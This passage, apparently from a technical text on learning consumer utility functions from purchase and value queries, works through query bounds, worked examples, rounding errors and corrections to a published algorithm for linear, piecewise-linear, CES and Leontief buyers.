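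If the weights have separate denominators, the ratio of two weights can have a larger denominator than either weight. Take four goods with weights $5/12$, $4/15$, $1/4$ and $1/15$, which add up to 1. Each numerator and denominator fits in four binary digits, but the ratio of the second weight to the first is $16/25$. A learner that only considers denominators up to 16 would miss this ratio, and the nearest fractions it could find are $7/11$ below and $9/14$ above. In general, the learner has to allow denominators up to $2^{2n}$ and shrink the range below $2^{-4n}$, which takes $6n + 1$ halvings.

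The number of halvings is proportional to $n$ in both cases. The method uses one query for the worthless goods and one search for each of the other $d - 1$ goods, so the total is at most $1 + (d-1)(4n+1)$ queries for a common denominator and $1 + (d-1)(6n+1)$ for separate ones. For 20 goods and weights of ten digits, these limits are 780 and 1,160 queries. Balcan and colleagues state the result as $O(nd)$, which doesn't rule out another method that uses fewer queries.

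### A seller who cannot lower the budget

The search requires a budget too small to buy several goods at once. Amin and colleagues studied a buyer with linear utility at the same time as Balcan and colleagues, but in their model the buyer's budget is fixed and no price may exceed 1. The seller therefore cannot raise all prices together to get the effect of a smaller budget, so the buyer may be able to afford several goods at once.

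The algorithm starts with every price at 1. It then picks a good that the buyer did not buy and lowers its price until the buyer does. At that point the good gives as much utility per unit of money as the least favoured good in the original purchase, so its price equals the ratio of its weight to that good's weight.

The weights of the buyer's favourites are harder to find. If the seller makes only one other good cheap, the buyer can take all of it for very little money and still afford the favourite. The algorithm therefore lowers the prices of all the less favoured goods together, in proportion to their weights, so that they all give the same utility per unit of money. Once this exceeds the favourite's utility per unit of money, the buyer gives up some or all of the favourite. The whole procedure takes $O(d \log((1-\delta)/\delta^2))$ queries. Since this logarithm is about $2\log(1/\delta)$,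 the number of queries per good is again proportional to the number of digits.

The seller cannot learn some ratios. Suppose there are two goods with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the budget is 1.5. If good 2 costs 0.5 or less, the buyer can afford all of both goods. If it costs more, it gives less than 0.2 of utility per unit of money, while good 1 gives at least 0.9. The buyer therefore takes all of good 1 at every permitted price. So does any buyer who values good 1 more than twice as much as good 2, and the seller cannot distinguish these buyers. This does not reduce the profit that Amin and colleagues want to maximise, because the seller charges the highest permitted price for such a good and the buyer still takes all of it.

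### Piecewise-linear utilities: slopes and lengths

For an SPLC function, the learner needs the slope $a_{jk}$ and the length $l_{jk}$ of each segment. All slopes and finite lengths are between $2^{-n}$ and $2^n$, and each good's last segment is infinitely long. We assume for now that the market offers as much of every good as the buyer can afford. The learner sets the slope of good 1's first segment to 1 and measures the other slopes relative to it. It again prices the goods it is not studying so high that the buyer does not buy them.

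To find the first slope of good $j$, the learner repeats the price search with a smaller budget, $\min\{1, p\}/2^{n+1}$. This budget buys at most $2^{-(n+1)}$ units, which is less than the shortest possible segment. The buyer therefore stays within the first segment of each good and behaves like a linear buyer with weights 1 and $a_{j1}$.

To find the length of that segment, the learner fixes the prices at $p_j = a_{j1}$ and $p_1 = 1 + \varepsilon$, for a small $\varepsilon$, and varies the budget. The utility per unit of money is then 1 on the first segment of good $j$, $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ on the first segment of good 1, and $a_{j2}/a_{j1}$ on the second segment of good $j$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, good 1 comes between the two segments of good $j$ in the buyer's order.

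The learner then offers a budget of $Tp_j$, enough for $T$ units of good $j$. If $T$ is at most $l_{j1}$, the buyer spends everything on good $j$. If $T$ is greater, the buyer finishes the segment with money left over and buys some of good 1. The learner can therefore find the segment length $l_{j1}$ by repeatedly halving the range of $T$.

Balcan and colleagues choose $\varepsilon = 2^{-(2n+1)}$. If the two slopes share a denominator, they differ by at least $2^{-n}$, and the larger slope is at most $2^n$, so $a_{j2}/a_{j1} \le 1 - 2^{-2n} = 1 - 2\varepsilon$. Since $(1 - 2\varepsilon)(1 + \varepsilon) < 1$, the second segment gives less than $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, as required. Slopes with separate denominators can differ by as little as $2^{-2n}$, so $\varepsilon$ must then be $2^{-(3n+1)}$.

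The later segments follow by induction. Suppose the learner knows the first $k$ segments of good $j$, and their lengths add up to $S$.

- **Slope of segment $k+1$.** The learner prices good 1 at 1 and good $j$ at some $p$ below $a_{jk}$, with a budget of $Sp + \min\{1,p\}/2^{n+1}$. Each known segment gives more than 1 per unit of money, so the buyer takes all $S$ units first. The small remainder goes on more of good $j$ if $a_{j(k+1)}$ is greater than $p$, and on good 1 if it is less.
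- **Length of segment $k+1$.** The learner sets $p_j = a_{j(k+1)}$ and $p_1 = 1 + \varepsilon$, offers a budget of $(S + T)p_j$, and halves the range of $T$ as before.

Before each length search, the learner tries $T = 2^{n+1}$. No finite segment is that long, so if the buyer still takes none of good 1, the segment is the last one. To learn the segments of good 1, the learner compares it with another good, whose first slope it now knows.

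### A buyer with two segments

Suppose a buyer values rice at a constant 1 per kilogram. The buyer values the first $2/5$ of a kilogram of lentils at $5/3$ per kilogram, and any more at $2/3$ per kilogram. The learner knows only that every slope and length is a fraction with a numerator and denominator of at most 7, so $n = 3$.

To find the first slope of lentils, the learner can use the seven prices in the table above with a budget of $1/16$ instead of 1. The buyer gets at most a sixteenth of a kilogram each time but makes the same choices between rice and lentils, and the learner finds a slope of $5/3$.

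To find the segment's length, the learner sets the price of lentils to $5/3$. The next smaller slope it has to consider is $3/2$, so a rice price of 1.05 is close enough to 1. Per unit of money, the first lentils give a utility of 1, rice gives about 0.95, and any further lentils give at most 0.9. With money for $T = 16$ kilograms of lentils, the buyer takes some rice, so the segment is not the last. The learner then halves $T$ until the buyer takes no rice, which happens at 0.25, and bisects between 0.25 and 0.5. The buyer takes no rice at 0.375 but takes some at 0.4375, so the length is between these values, where the candidates are $2/5$ and $3/7$. The buyer also takes rice at $T = 0.40625$, so the length is $2/5$.

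The amounts in the answers allow a shortcut that this search does not use. At $T = 0.4375$, the buyer took 0.4 kilograms of lentils and about 0.06 kilograms of rice. The first segment of rice must be longer than that, so the buyer was still on it and had not gone back to lentils. The first segment of lentils is therefore exactly 0.4 kilograms long.

For the second slope, rice costs 1 and the budget is $0.4p + \min\{1,p\}/16$, where $p$ is the price of lentils. The learner tries lentil prices of 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875. The buyer takes at least 0.4 kilograms of lentils every time, but takes more only at 0.5 and 0.625. The slope is therefore between 0.625 and 0.6875, and $2/3$ is the only candidate in that range.

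The learner then sets the price of lentils to $2/3$ and that of rice to 1.05, and offers enough money for 16.4 kilograms of lentils. The buyer spends it all on lentils, so there is no third segment. One more query, comparing rice with lentils, shows that rice has only one segment. The learner has found the whole function with 24 queries.

### The count, and corrections to the published version

For utilities with at most $\kappa$ segments per good, Balcan and colleagues obtain a bound of $O(n\kappa d)$ queries, since each segment takes one price search and one budget search. The table below compares the number of halving steps in their pseudocode with the number that guarantees only one candidate remains.

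| Search | Starting range | Smallest gap between candidates | Published halvings | Sufficient halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of linear weights, common denominator | $2^{2n}$ | $2^{-2n}$ | $4n+1$ | $4n+1$ |
| Ratio of linear weights, separate denominators | $2^{2n}$ | $2^{-4n}$ | $4n+1$ | $6n+1$ |
| Slope of a segment | $2^n$ | $2^{-2n}$ | $4n+1$ | $3n+1$ |
| Length, multiples of $2^{-n}$ | $2^{n+1}$ | $2^{-n}$ | $2n+2$ | $2n+2$ |
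| Length, any denominator up to $2^n$ | $2^{n+1}$ | $2^{-2n}$ | $2n+2$ | $3n+2$ |

The shortfall in the last row affects the buyer with two segments. With $n = 3$, the published search stops after eight halvings, when both $2/5$ and $3/7$ are still possible, and its rounding rule then returns $3/7$. Eleven halvings are always enough. With the larger number of halvings, a segment takes at most $7n + 4$ queries, including the test for the last segment, so the bound $O(n\kappa d)$ still holds.

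Anyone who implements the pseudocode also has to correct three details. The slope search divides the small budget by $2^{-(n+1)}$ where it should multiply, which would give the buyer far too much money. From the second segment on, it checks whether the buyer took any of good $j$, but it should check whether they took more than $S$ units, because they always take the first $S$. The length search adds only the latest segment's length to $T$, but it should add the lengths of all the earlier segments, which matters from the third segment on. None of these changes affects the order of the bound.

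### Segments beyond the amount on sale

In the formal model, the market offers only one unit of each good, so the test for the last segment never succeeds. A buyer with enough money for $2^{n+1}$ units of good $j$ buys the one unit on sale and spends the rest on good 1, just as they would if the segment ended at one unit.

The learner can avoid this problem by limiting the search to the stock. If $s$ units of good $j$ are on sale, the learner offers a budget of $sp_j$, exactly enough to buy them all. If the buyer takes none of good 1, the current segment lasts at least until the stock runs out, and the learner can move on to the next good. In the slope search, the extra money must also be less than the cost of the remaining stock.

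The learner then knows the utility function only for amounts that the market offers. Suppose the buyer in the example also has a third segment, so that lentils beyond 1.2 kilograms are worth $1/5$ per kilogram. If the shop never stocks more than one kilogram, the learner finds a slope of $5/3$ up to 0.4 kilograms and $2/3$ from there to one kilogram. It cannot determine whether the second segment ends at 1.2 kilograms, at 2 kilograms, or not at all.

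As long as the stock stays the same, the learned function predicts every purchase correctly. But suppose the shop later stocks three kilograms of each good, with rice at 1, lentils at 0.5 and a budget of 1.5. If the learner assumes the second segment continues, it will predict that the buyer takes three kilograms of lentils. The real buyer takes 1.2 kilograms of lentils and spends the remaining 0.9 on rice.

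## CES and Leontief utilities: one or two queries

A linear buyer with a small budget usually spends it all on one good, so the learner finds out only which of two goods gives more utility per unit of money. A Leontief buyer, or a CES buyer with $\rho < 1$, buys some of every good they value, and equations relate the amounts to the weights, so a single purchase gives exact information about all the weights at once. Balcan and colleagues use this to learn a Leontief function from one query and a CES function from two, regardless of the number of goods or of digits in the parameters.

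### Leontief: one purchase

Every purchase by a Leontief buyer has the form $x = \beta a$ derived earlier, where $\beta$ is the utility reached.

The learner sets every price to 1 and the budget to 0.5. Utility $u$ then costs $u \sum_j a_j = u$, so the buyer can afford a utility of 0.5. This takes at most half a unit of any good, so nothing runs out. Hence $\beta = 0.5$ and

$$a_j = 2x_j.$$

The cook whose recipe calls for one part flour to two parts milk buys $(1/6, 1/3)$, and doubling these amounts gives the weights $(1/3, 2/3)$.

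These prices simplify the arithmetic, but any positive prices and budget would work. The purchase is always a multiple of $a$, so the learner can find the weights by dividing each amount by the sum of the amounts. The cook in an earlier example, who had 3 to spend, bought $(0.5, 1)$, which gives the same weights. The method could fail if a price were zero. If flour were free, for example, the cheapest-bundle rule would not exclude surplus flour.

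Learning from value queries, which return a bundle's utility directly, would be slower. Balcan and colleagues' method for Leontief functions takes up to $2d$ value queries, because each answer gives one number rather than the $d$ numbers in a purchase.

### CES: two purchases

For a CES buyer the amounts also depend on $\rho$. If no good runs out, the ratio condition derived earlier holds for every pair of valued goods. In logarithms it reads

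$$\log\frac{x_j}{x_k} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{a_j}{a_k} - \log\frac{p_j}{p_k}\right), \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

The number $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which gives the family its name. If the price of vegetables relative to fruit rises by 1%, the buyer's ratio of vegetables to fruit falls by about $\sigma$%. On a graph of the log amount ratio against the log price ratio, the buyer's choices lie on a straight line with slope $-\sigma$. Each purchase gives one point on the line, and two points determine it.

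One purchase at unit prices is not enough to identify a CES utility function. Suppose a buyer with a budget of 0.5 takes 0.1 kilograms of fruit and 0.4 of vegetables. The parameters could be $\rho = 1/2$ with weights $(1/3, 2/3)$, $\rho = 0$ with weights $(1/5, 4/5)$, or $\rho = -1$ with weights $(1/17, 16/17)$. Buyers with these three sets of parameters respond differently to a price change.

The algorithm therefore asks two queries, both with a budget of 0.5. In the first, every price is 1. In the second, good $j$ costs $j$. The buyer can never afford a whole unit of anything, so the ratio condition applies. Writing $x^1$ and $x^2$ for the two purchases, we get

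$$(1-\rho)\log\frac{x^1_j}{x^1_1} = \log\frac{a_j}{a_1}, \qquad (1-\rho)\log\frac{x^2_j}{x^2_1} = \log\frac{a_j}{a_1} - \log j.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the unknown weights:

$$1-\rho = \frac{\log j}{\log(x^1_j/x^1_1) - \log(x^2_j/x^2_1)}.$$

With $\rho$ known, the first purchase gives all the weights, since $a_j$ is proportional to $(x^1_j)^{1-\rho}$ and the weights add up to 1.

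Take the buyer with $a = (1/3, 2/3)$ and $\rho = 1/2$. At prices $(1, 1)$ the purchase is $(0.1, 0.4)$, and at prices $(1, 2)$ it is $(1/6, 1/6)$. The ratio of vegetables to fruit is 4 in the first purchase and 1 in the second, so

$$1-\rho = \frac{\log 2}{\log 4 - \log 1} = \frac12, \qquad \frac{a_2}{a_1} = 4^{1/2} = 2,$$

which returns $\rho = 1/2$ and the weights $(1/3, 2/3)$.

The last line of the published derivation omits the factor $1-\rho$ in front of $\log(x^2_j/x^2_1)$. This does not affect the example, because that logarithm is zero, but for a buyer with equal weights and $\rho = 1/2$ the published line would give the false equation $0 = -\log 2$.

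Each additional good adds one unknown weight, but it also adds one amount to the first purchase, so the number of queries stays at two. With three or more valued goods, the second purchase gives more equations than the learner needs. Comparing each other good with good 1 gives a value of $\rho$, and if these values differ, the buyer does not have a CES function. This method requires seeing a single buyer's purchases. *Learning Market Parameters using Aggregate Demand Queries* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2016) needs more queries when the learner sees only the total bought by several buyers.

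### Amounts read without error

The query budget for a linear buyer grows with the bit length $n$, but here $n$ does not appear at all. The reason is that the oracle returns real numbers and the learner reads them perfectly. At unit prices, a CES buyer with weights $(1/3, 2/3)$ and $\rho = -1$ takes $\sqrt{2}$ times as much of the second good as of the first. No finite number of decimals expresses that ratio, so no real shop could report this answer in full. (How much information one answer can carry is a question for the next section.)

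To see what rounding does, suppose the shop's scale shows hundredths of a kilogram. The first query is again at unit prices, and the second keeps fruit at 1 but varies the price of vegetables. Rutherford (2002), in *Lecture Notes on Constant Elasticity Functions*, gives the amounts a two-good CES buyer chooses. In the notation used here they are

$$x_j = \frac{B\,(a_j/p_j)^{\sigma}}{a_1^{\sigma}p_1^{1-\sigma} + a_2^{\sigma}p_2^{1-\sigma}}.$$

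For the buyer with $\rho = 1/2$ and weights $(1/3, 2/3)$, the first purchase is $(0.1, 0.4)$, which the scale shows correctly. The table gives the second purchase and the parameters the learner would compute from the rounded amounts.

| Second price of vegetables | True purchase | Rounded purchase | Computed $\rho$ | Computed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.1667, 0.1667) | (0.17, 0.17) | 0.50 | (0.33, 0.67) |
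| 1.5 | (0.1364, 0.2424) | (0.14, 0.24) | 0.52 | (0.34, 0.66) |
| 1.2 | (0.1154, 0.3205) | (0.12, 0.32) | 0.55 | (0.35, 0.65) |
| 1.1 | (0.1078, 0.3565) | (0.11, 0.36) | 0.53 | (0.34, 0.66) |
| 1.05 | (0.1040, 0.3772) | (0.10, 0.38) | 0.05 | (0.21, 0.79) |
| 1.02 | (0.1016, 0.3906) | (0.10, 0.39) | 0.22 | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 1.01 | (0.1008, 0.3952) | (0.10, 0.40) | none | none |

The first row is exact only because both amounts happen to round up by the same proportion. In the last row, the two rounded purchases are identical, so the formula divides by zero. The learner would mistake this buyer, who readily swaps fruit for vegetables, for a Leontief buyer who wants them in a fixed ratio of 1 to 4.

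The error does not grow in every row, since rounding sometimes happens to help, but its possible size does. Let $q$ be the second price of vegetables, and let $e$ be the error that rounding causes in the difference between the two log amount ratios. The learner then computes an elasticity of

$$\hat\sigma = \sigma + \frac{e}{\log q}.$$

With natural logarithms, $e$ is at most about 0.06 in every row. At a price of 2, the computed elasticity can therefore be wrong by at most 0.09 when the true elasticity is 2. The error can reach about 1.3 at a price of 1.05, and about 6 at 1.01. A scale accurate to a gram reduces the error and gives $\rho = 0.56$ in the last row.

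Setting the prices too far apart can also make the computed $\rho$ inaccurate. If vegetables cost 10, the buyer takes only 0.014 kilograms of them, the scale rounds this to 0.01, and the computed $\rho$ is 0.54. A price around 2 works well for this buyer because it is far enough from 1 but keeps both amounts large compared with the rounding.

Other values of $\rho$ cause trouble even at the first query. With $\rho = 0.9$ and the same weights, the buyer takes 1,024 times as many vegetables as fruit. The scale shows no fruit, so the learner would conclude that fruit is worthless to this buyer. With $\rho = -9$, the amounts are almost equal, at 0.241 and 0.259, and the learner has to raise their ratio to the tenth power to find the ratio of the weights. Even a learner who already knew $\rho$ would compute a weight ratio of 2.23 instead of 2 from the rounded amounts 0.24 and 0.26.

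### When a limit on the digits helps

As with the linear buyer, if the parameters are known to be short fractions, rounding can turn an approximate result into an exact one. Suppose no denominator exceeds 7. At a second price of 1.5, rounding the computed values to the nearest such fractions gives the correct parameters, $1/2$ for $\rho$ and $1/3$ and $2/3$ for the weights. At 1.2, rounding gives the wrong $\rho$, because the computed value of 0.55 is closer to $4/7$ than to $1/2$.

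For a Leontief buyer, this repair always works if the amounts are rounded to $2n+2$ binary places, because the candidates for a weight are again at least $2^{-2n}$ apart and the error in a weight is twice the error in the amount.

Learning a CES buyer's utility may require far more precise answers. Let the weights be $(1/3, 2/3)$ and $\rho = 1022/1023$, so that every numerator and denominator fits in ten binary digits. At unit prices the buyer takes $2^{1023}$ times as much of good 2 as of good 1. The amount of good 1 has more than 300 zeros after the decimal point, so it rounds to zero if the answer is given to only 300 places. The algorithm uses only two queries, but for some buyers it needs answers accurate to hundreds of decimal places.

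Economists who fit CES functions to noisy data also find $\rho$ harder to estimate than the weights. Henningsen and Henningsen (2011), in *Econometric Estimation of the "Constant Elasticity of Substitution" Function in R*, generated 200 outputs of a two-input CES production function and added random errors. In the notation used here, the true $\rho$ was $-0.5$ and their least-squares estimate was $-0.54$, with a standard error of 0.29. The true first weight was 0.6 and their estimate was 0.62, with a standard error of 0.03. They note that the fit is often almost equally good over a wide range of $\rho$. These numbers don't apply to purchases, because the data were outputs, but the difficulty with $\rho$ is similar.

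Researchers in experimental design, who study how to choose informative questions, treat the problem as statistical. In *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025), a simulated person compares two baskets of three goods on a sliding scale from 0 to 1, with random noise. The learner starts with a prior distribution over the CES parameters and has ten comparisons to narrow it down. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) uses much the same task, and neither paper tries to identify the parameters exactly.

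### Cases that need separate handling

**Goods of zero weight.** A Leontief buyer, or a CES buyer with $\rho < 1$, buys none of a good only if its weight is zero, so in the exact model the first purchase identifies the zero-weight goods and the learner drops them.

If good 1 is among the worthless goods, the formulas above would divide by zero, so the learner has to compare the other goods with one the buyer did take. The prices $1, 2, \dots, d$ in the second query are all different, so the learner can fix both queries in advance without knowing which goods the buyer values. If the buyer values only one good, there is no ratio from which to compute $\rho$, but the learner doesn't need it because the CES formula reduces to the amount of that good for any $\rho$.

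When $\rho = 0$, the buyer has a Cobb–Douglas function and spends a share $a_j$ of the budget on good $j$, so with weights $(1/3, 2/3)$ the two purchases are $(1/6, 1/3)$ and $(1/6, 1/6)$. The algorithm correctly returns $1 - \rho = 1$, and the learner only has to output the Cobb–Douglas formula instead of the usual CES formula. Values of $\rho$ very close to zero can cause numerical problems, because evaluating the learned function means raising numbers to a tiny power and then raising the result to an enormous one. For two-input functions, Henningsen and Henningsen's software switches to an approximation when $\rho$ is within $5 \times 10^{-6}$ of zero.

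The published definition of the CES class includes linear functions ($\rho = 1$), but the proof assumes $\rho < 1$. At unit prices, a linear buyer with weights $(1/3, 2/3)$ and a budget of 0.5 spends all of it on good 2, as does a CES buyer who values only good 2. A third query, with unit prices and a budget of $d$, distinguishes them by revealing which goods have positive weight.

If a good in this third purchase was missing from either of the first two, the buyer is linear. The test works even if the weights are all equal and the buyer happens to take some of each good at unit prices, because the prices differ in the second query and such a buyer then takes only the cheapest of the goods they value. Once the learner knows that $\rho = 1$, it has to find the weights with the binary searches of the previous section, and the number of queries again grows with both $n$ and $d$.

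## The least number of queries that could suffice

The algorithms described so far need one query for a Leontief buyer and two for a CES buyer, but hundreds for a linear buyer with 16 goods. A better algorithm could reduce that last number, but there is a limit because a linear buyer's answers carry limited information. Balcan and colleagues do not prove a lower bound on the number of queries. Except where a source is named, the bounds and faster searches below are original calculations for their model, not published theorems.

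### Counting the answers

Suppose a query never has more than $K$ possible answers. The learner's second query can depend only on the first answer, so there are at most $K$ different second queries. After $m$ queries there are at most $K^m$ different sequences of answers. The learner names one function after each sequence, so it can name at most $K^m$ functions in all. To learn a class $\mathcal{H}$ it therefore needs

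$$K^m \ge |\mathcal{H}|, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m \ge \frac{\log_2 |\mathcal{H}|}{\log_2 K}.$$

The numerator is the number of bits needed to identify the true function, and the denominator is the most bits one answer can carry. This is the standard decision-tree argument, which Goldberg and colleagues also use for their auction bidders.

Suppose the weights of a linear utility are proportional to $d$ whole numbers of at most $n$ binary digits each. There are $2^{nd}$ lists of such numbers. Some lists describe the same buyer, as $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ do, but with 16 goods only about one list in 65,000 is a duplicate. The learner therefore needs roughly $nd$ bits of information.

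How much an answer reveals depends on the budget. If the buyer can afford no more than one unit of any single good, they spend everything on the good with the most utility per unit of money. There are then $d$ possible answers, so each answer provides at most $\log_2 d$ bits of information.

With a larger budget, the buyer takes some goods whole, at most one in part, and none of the rest. This also holds in a tie if the buyer takes the lexicographically first bundle. The prices and the budget fix the amount of the last good bought, so the answer depends only on which good that is and which others the buyer takes whole. That gives at most $d\,2^{d-1}$ answers. If the buyer runs out of useful goods before running out of money, at most $2^d$ more answers are possible. Each answer therefore provides at most about $d + \log_2 d$ bits.

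The learner needs at least about $nd/\log_2 d$ queries if the buyer can afford only one good at a time, and at least about $n$ if the budget is unrestricted.

With $d = 16$ and $n = 10$, the learner has to find 160 bits. If the buyer can afford only one good, each answer carries at most 4 bits, so the learner needs at least 40 queries. If the budget can be anything, each answer carries at most 19.2 bits, so the learner needs at least nine. The published binary search uses up to 616 queries, partly because it compares only two goods at a time. Each comparison yields one bit, so any method that works this way needs at least 160 queries.

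These figures drop a little if the weights, once scaled to sum to 1, must still have $n$-digit numerators and a common $n$-digit denominator. The class then has about $2^{116}$ members, and the bounds fall from 40 and nine to 29 and seven.

### When only one good is affordable

A counting bound can be far too low. Suppose the learner knows that 15 of 16 goods have equal weights and that the remaining one, the light good, has half that weight, but not which one it is. There are only 16 candidates, so by counting, a single 4-bit answer might be enough. But if the buyer can afford only one good, they buy the cheapest unless it is the light one. Each answer may then rule out only one good, so the learner needs 15 queries in the worst case. With a larger budget, one query is enough, because if every price is 1 and the budget is 15, the buyer takes everything except the light good.

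Zhang and Conitzer (2020), in *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent*, found the same two obstacles for a buyer of indivisible goods and gave an algorithm that matches their lower bounds to leading order. In the simplest case, their buyer takes the one good with the largest difference $v_j - p_j$ between value and price. A linear buyer with a small budget takes the good with the largest $a_j/p_j$, or equivalently the largest $\log a_j - \log p_j$, so the two problems are the same after taking logarithms.

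Biased binary search compares all the goods with a reference good at once. Suppose there are 15 other goods, each with a range of possible ratios to the reference good. The learner sets each price so that only the top eighth of that good's range, on a logarithmic scale, lies above it. If the buyer takes the reference good, all 15 ranges lose their top eighth, which leaves $(7/8)^{15}$, or about 13%, of the possible combinations. If the buyer takes another good, that good's range shrinks to its top eighth, which leaves 12.5%. Either answer gives about three bits of information, compared with one bit from halving a single range.

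For whole-number values up to $W$, Zhang and Conitzer need about $d\log W/\log d + d$ queries. If a linear buyer's weights have $n$ digits, the learner can treat their logarithms, which are not whole numbers, as multiples of a small enough step, making $\log_2 W$ about $2n + \log_2 n$. The number of queries is then of order $nd/\log d + d$, within a constant factor of the lower bounds for one affordable good.

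### Using the whole budget

Zhang and Conitzer also remark that when a buyer decides on each good independently, the learner can run all the binary searches in parallel. A fixed budget makes the decisions depend on each other, because money spent on one good is not available for another. The learner can still run the searches in parallel if it chooses the budget well.

Suppose a buyer's weights for lentils, rice, beans and barley are in the ratio 7:5:3:2. The learner first sets every price to 1 and the budget to 0.5. The buyer takes half a kilogram of lentils, so lentils have the largest weight and every other weight is between 0 and 1 times that of lentils.

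The learner then keeps lentils at 1 and prices the other three goods at 0.5, the middle of their ranges. With a budget of 1.25, the buyer takes a kilogram of rice and spends the other 0.75 on lentils. Because the buyer takes only part of the lentils, the basket must contain every good they prefer to lentils at these prices and no good they like less. Rice is therefore worth more than half as much as lentils, and beans and barley less than half, so this one query has halved the ranges of all three goods.

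In the next step, rice costs 0.75, beans and barley cost 0.25 each, and the budget is 1.125. The buyer takes all the beans and barley and 0.625 kilograms of lentils. We now know that the value of rice is between 1/2 and 3/4, and that the values of beans and barley are each between 1/4 and 1/2.

The first budget the learner tries may be unsuitable. It is too small if the buyer takes no lentils and too large if they take all of them. The learner can find a suitable budget by another binary search. No good costs more than lentils, so all the goods together cost less than $d$. The suitable budgets cover an interval of length 1, so at most $\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$ attempts are enough. This is why the reference good should be the one with the largest weight.

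Two different candidates for a ratio are more than $2^{-2n}$ apart, so $2n$ rounds of halving identify every ratio. The total is at most

$$1 + 2n\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$$

queries, or 81 for 16 goods and ten digits. This is far fewer than 616, and even fewer than the 160 that any method restricted to two goods at a time would need.

A gap remains between 81 and the lower bound of nine. It appears to be an open question whether a learner can reduce the number of queries from about $2n\log_2 d$ to a number proportional to $n$. Later work by Bei and colleagues on several linear buyers does not narrow the gap, since their bound for one buyer is again $O(nd)$.

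### Weights of unlimited precision

The same count shows that no fixed number of queries can identify a linear buyer whose weights may be any real numbers. Even with two goods, there are infinitely many such buyers but only $K^m$ sequences of answers, so at least one sequence must fit infinitely many buyers. A different tie-breaking rule would not help. Even if buyers divided their money among tied goods in some recognisable way, the answer would depend only on which goods they prefer, reject or are indifferent about, so each query would have at most $3^d$ possible answers.

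Allowing only fractions does not solve the problem if they can be arbitrarily long. This is why the bit length $n$ must be bounded.

A learner that accepts a small error does not need such a limit. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) gives an algorithm that estimates real weights to within $\varepsilon$ from $O(d\log(\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon))$ choices between two options. The number of choices grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

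The counting argument gives no lower bound for CES and Leontief buyers, because their answers can take infinitely many values ($K$ is infinite). Two queries identify a CES function even if its weights and $\rho$ are arbitrary real numbers.

When the parameters are real and the buyer values at least two goods, the minimum is two queries. One query is not enough because different CES functions can explain the same purchase, as three did in the earlier example. If a buyer purchases $x$ at prices $p$ without exhausting any good, then for any $\rho < 1$, a CES function with weights proportional to $p_j x_j^{1-\rho}$ explains the purchase.

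One query can be enough in principle if the parameters are fractions. Suppose fruit costs 1, vegetables cost $\pi$, and the budget is too small to exhaust either. Two different CES buyers with fractional parameters would buy the goods in the same ratio only if $\pi$ were the root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, which it is not. The amounts bought therefore identify the buyer, but only if the learner can read them with extreme precision.

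The counting argument applies again once we round the amounts. A scale that shows hundredths has 101 possible readings for an amount between 0 and 1, so 16 amounts give at most 107 bits. If a Leontief buyer's weights are proportional to ten-digit binary numbers, the learner needs about 160 bits, so one weighed purchase can't be enough.

### Asking for values instead

Balcan and colleagues also give algorithms for value queries, which return a bundle's utility. Their results for the two kinds of query compare as follows.

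| Family | Revealed-preference queries | Value queries |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $O(nd)$ | $d$ |
| SPLC, at most $\kappa$ segments per good | $O(n\kappa d)$ | $O(n\kappa d)$ |
| CES | 2 | $d$, if $\rho$ is known |
| Leontief | 1 | $2d$ |

For a linear function, the learner asks for the value of one unit of each good on its own, and each answer is that good's weight. A purchase would show only how the weights compare with the prices.

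For a Leontief function the advantage is reversed, because the value depends only on the good that runs out first. Here $d$ queries are enough, one for each good. In the query for good $k$, the learner offers a tiny amount $x_k$ of that good and a full unit of everything else. If good $k$ has positive weight, it runs out first and the value is $x_k/a_k$, which is far below 1. If it has no weight, the value is at least 1. The learner could first identify the goods with positive weight by leaving out each good in turn to see whether the bundle becomes worthless, but these $d$ extra queries are unnecessary.

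For a CES function with known $\rho$, the published method again asks for the value of one unit of each good alone. The answer is $a_k^{1/\rho}$, so $a_k = U^\rho$. (The paper prints the exponent as $1/\rho$.) This fails if $\rho$ is negative, because a bundle without the other goods is then worth nothing. The learner can instead offer half a unit of good $k$ and one unit of every other good, which gives

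$$a_k = \frac{U^\rho - 1}{2^{-\rho} - 1}.$$

For an SPLC function, the learner finds each slope from the value of a small extra amount, and each length by binary search. The binary search uses only one bit of each answer, although each answer is an exact number. For example, the buyer from the earlier example values lentils at $5/3$ per kilogram up to $2/5$ of a kilogram and at $2/3$ per kilogram after that. If the market offers enough lentils, the learner can use the values of 10 and 11 kilograms to find that the last segment lies on the line $\frac{2}{3}x + 0.4$. The first segment lies on $\frac{5}{3}x$, and the lines cross at $x = 0.4$. The value of 0.4 kilograms lies on both lines, so there is no segment in between, and the learner has found the length without a binary search.

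The $d$ value queries for a linear function are not always necessary either. Suppose the three weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the learner knows that each has two decimal places. The bundle $(1, 0.01, 0.0001)$ has value 0.403525, so the learner can read all three weights from the digits of this one answer.

This shortcut requires divisible goods and very precise answers. *Simplicity in Auctions Revisited* (2022) considers indivisible items whose values add up, so each answer gives one linear equation. A deterministic learner that asks fewer than $d-1$ value queries cannot always find even the least valuable item.

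If the item values are whole numbers with a known total $W$, counting gives a smaller bound, because each answer carries at most $\log_2(W+1)$ bits. For 16 items and a total of 1,000, this bound is 11 queries. *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* (2022) studies this problem in terms of weighing sets of coins. Its schemes match the counting bound up to a constant factor when $W$ is at most proportional to the number of coins.

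Value queries may also be harder to use with real buyers. Zhang and Conitzer point out that people may not know what a bundle is worth to them, or may refuse to say because the seller could exploit the answer. A grocer can usually only set prices and see what customers buy.

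## Statistical learning from randomly drawn prices

The algorithms described so far require the learner to set prices, but a researcher with a year of till receipts has to work with whatever prices occurred. Statistical learning covers this case by assuming that prices and budgets are drawn at random. The learner tries to predict most future purchases instead of identifying the utility function.

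### The definition

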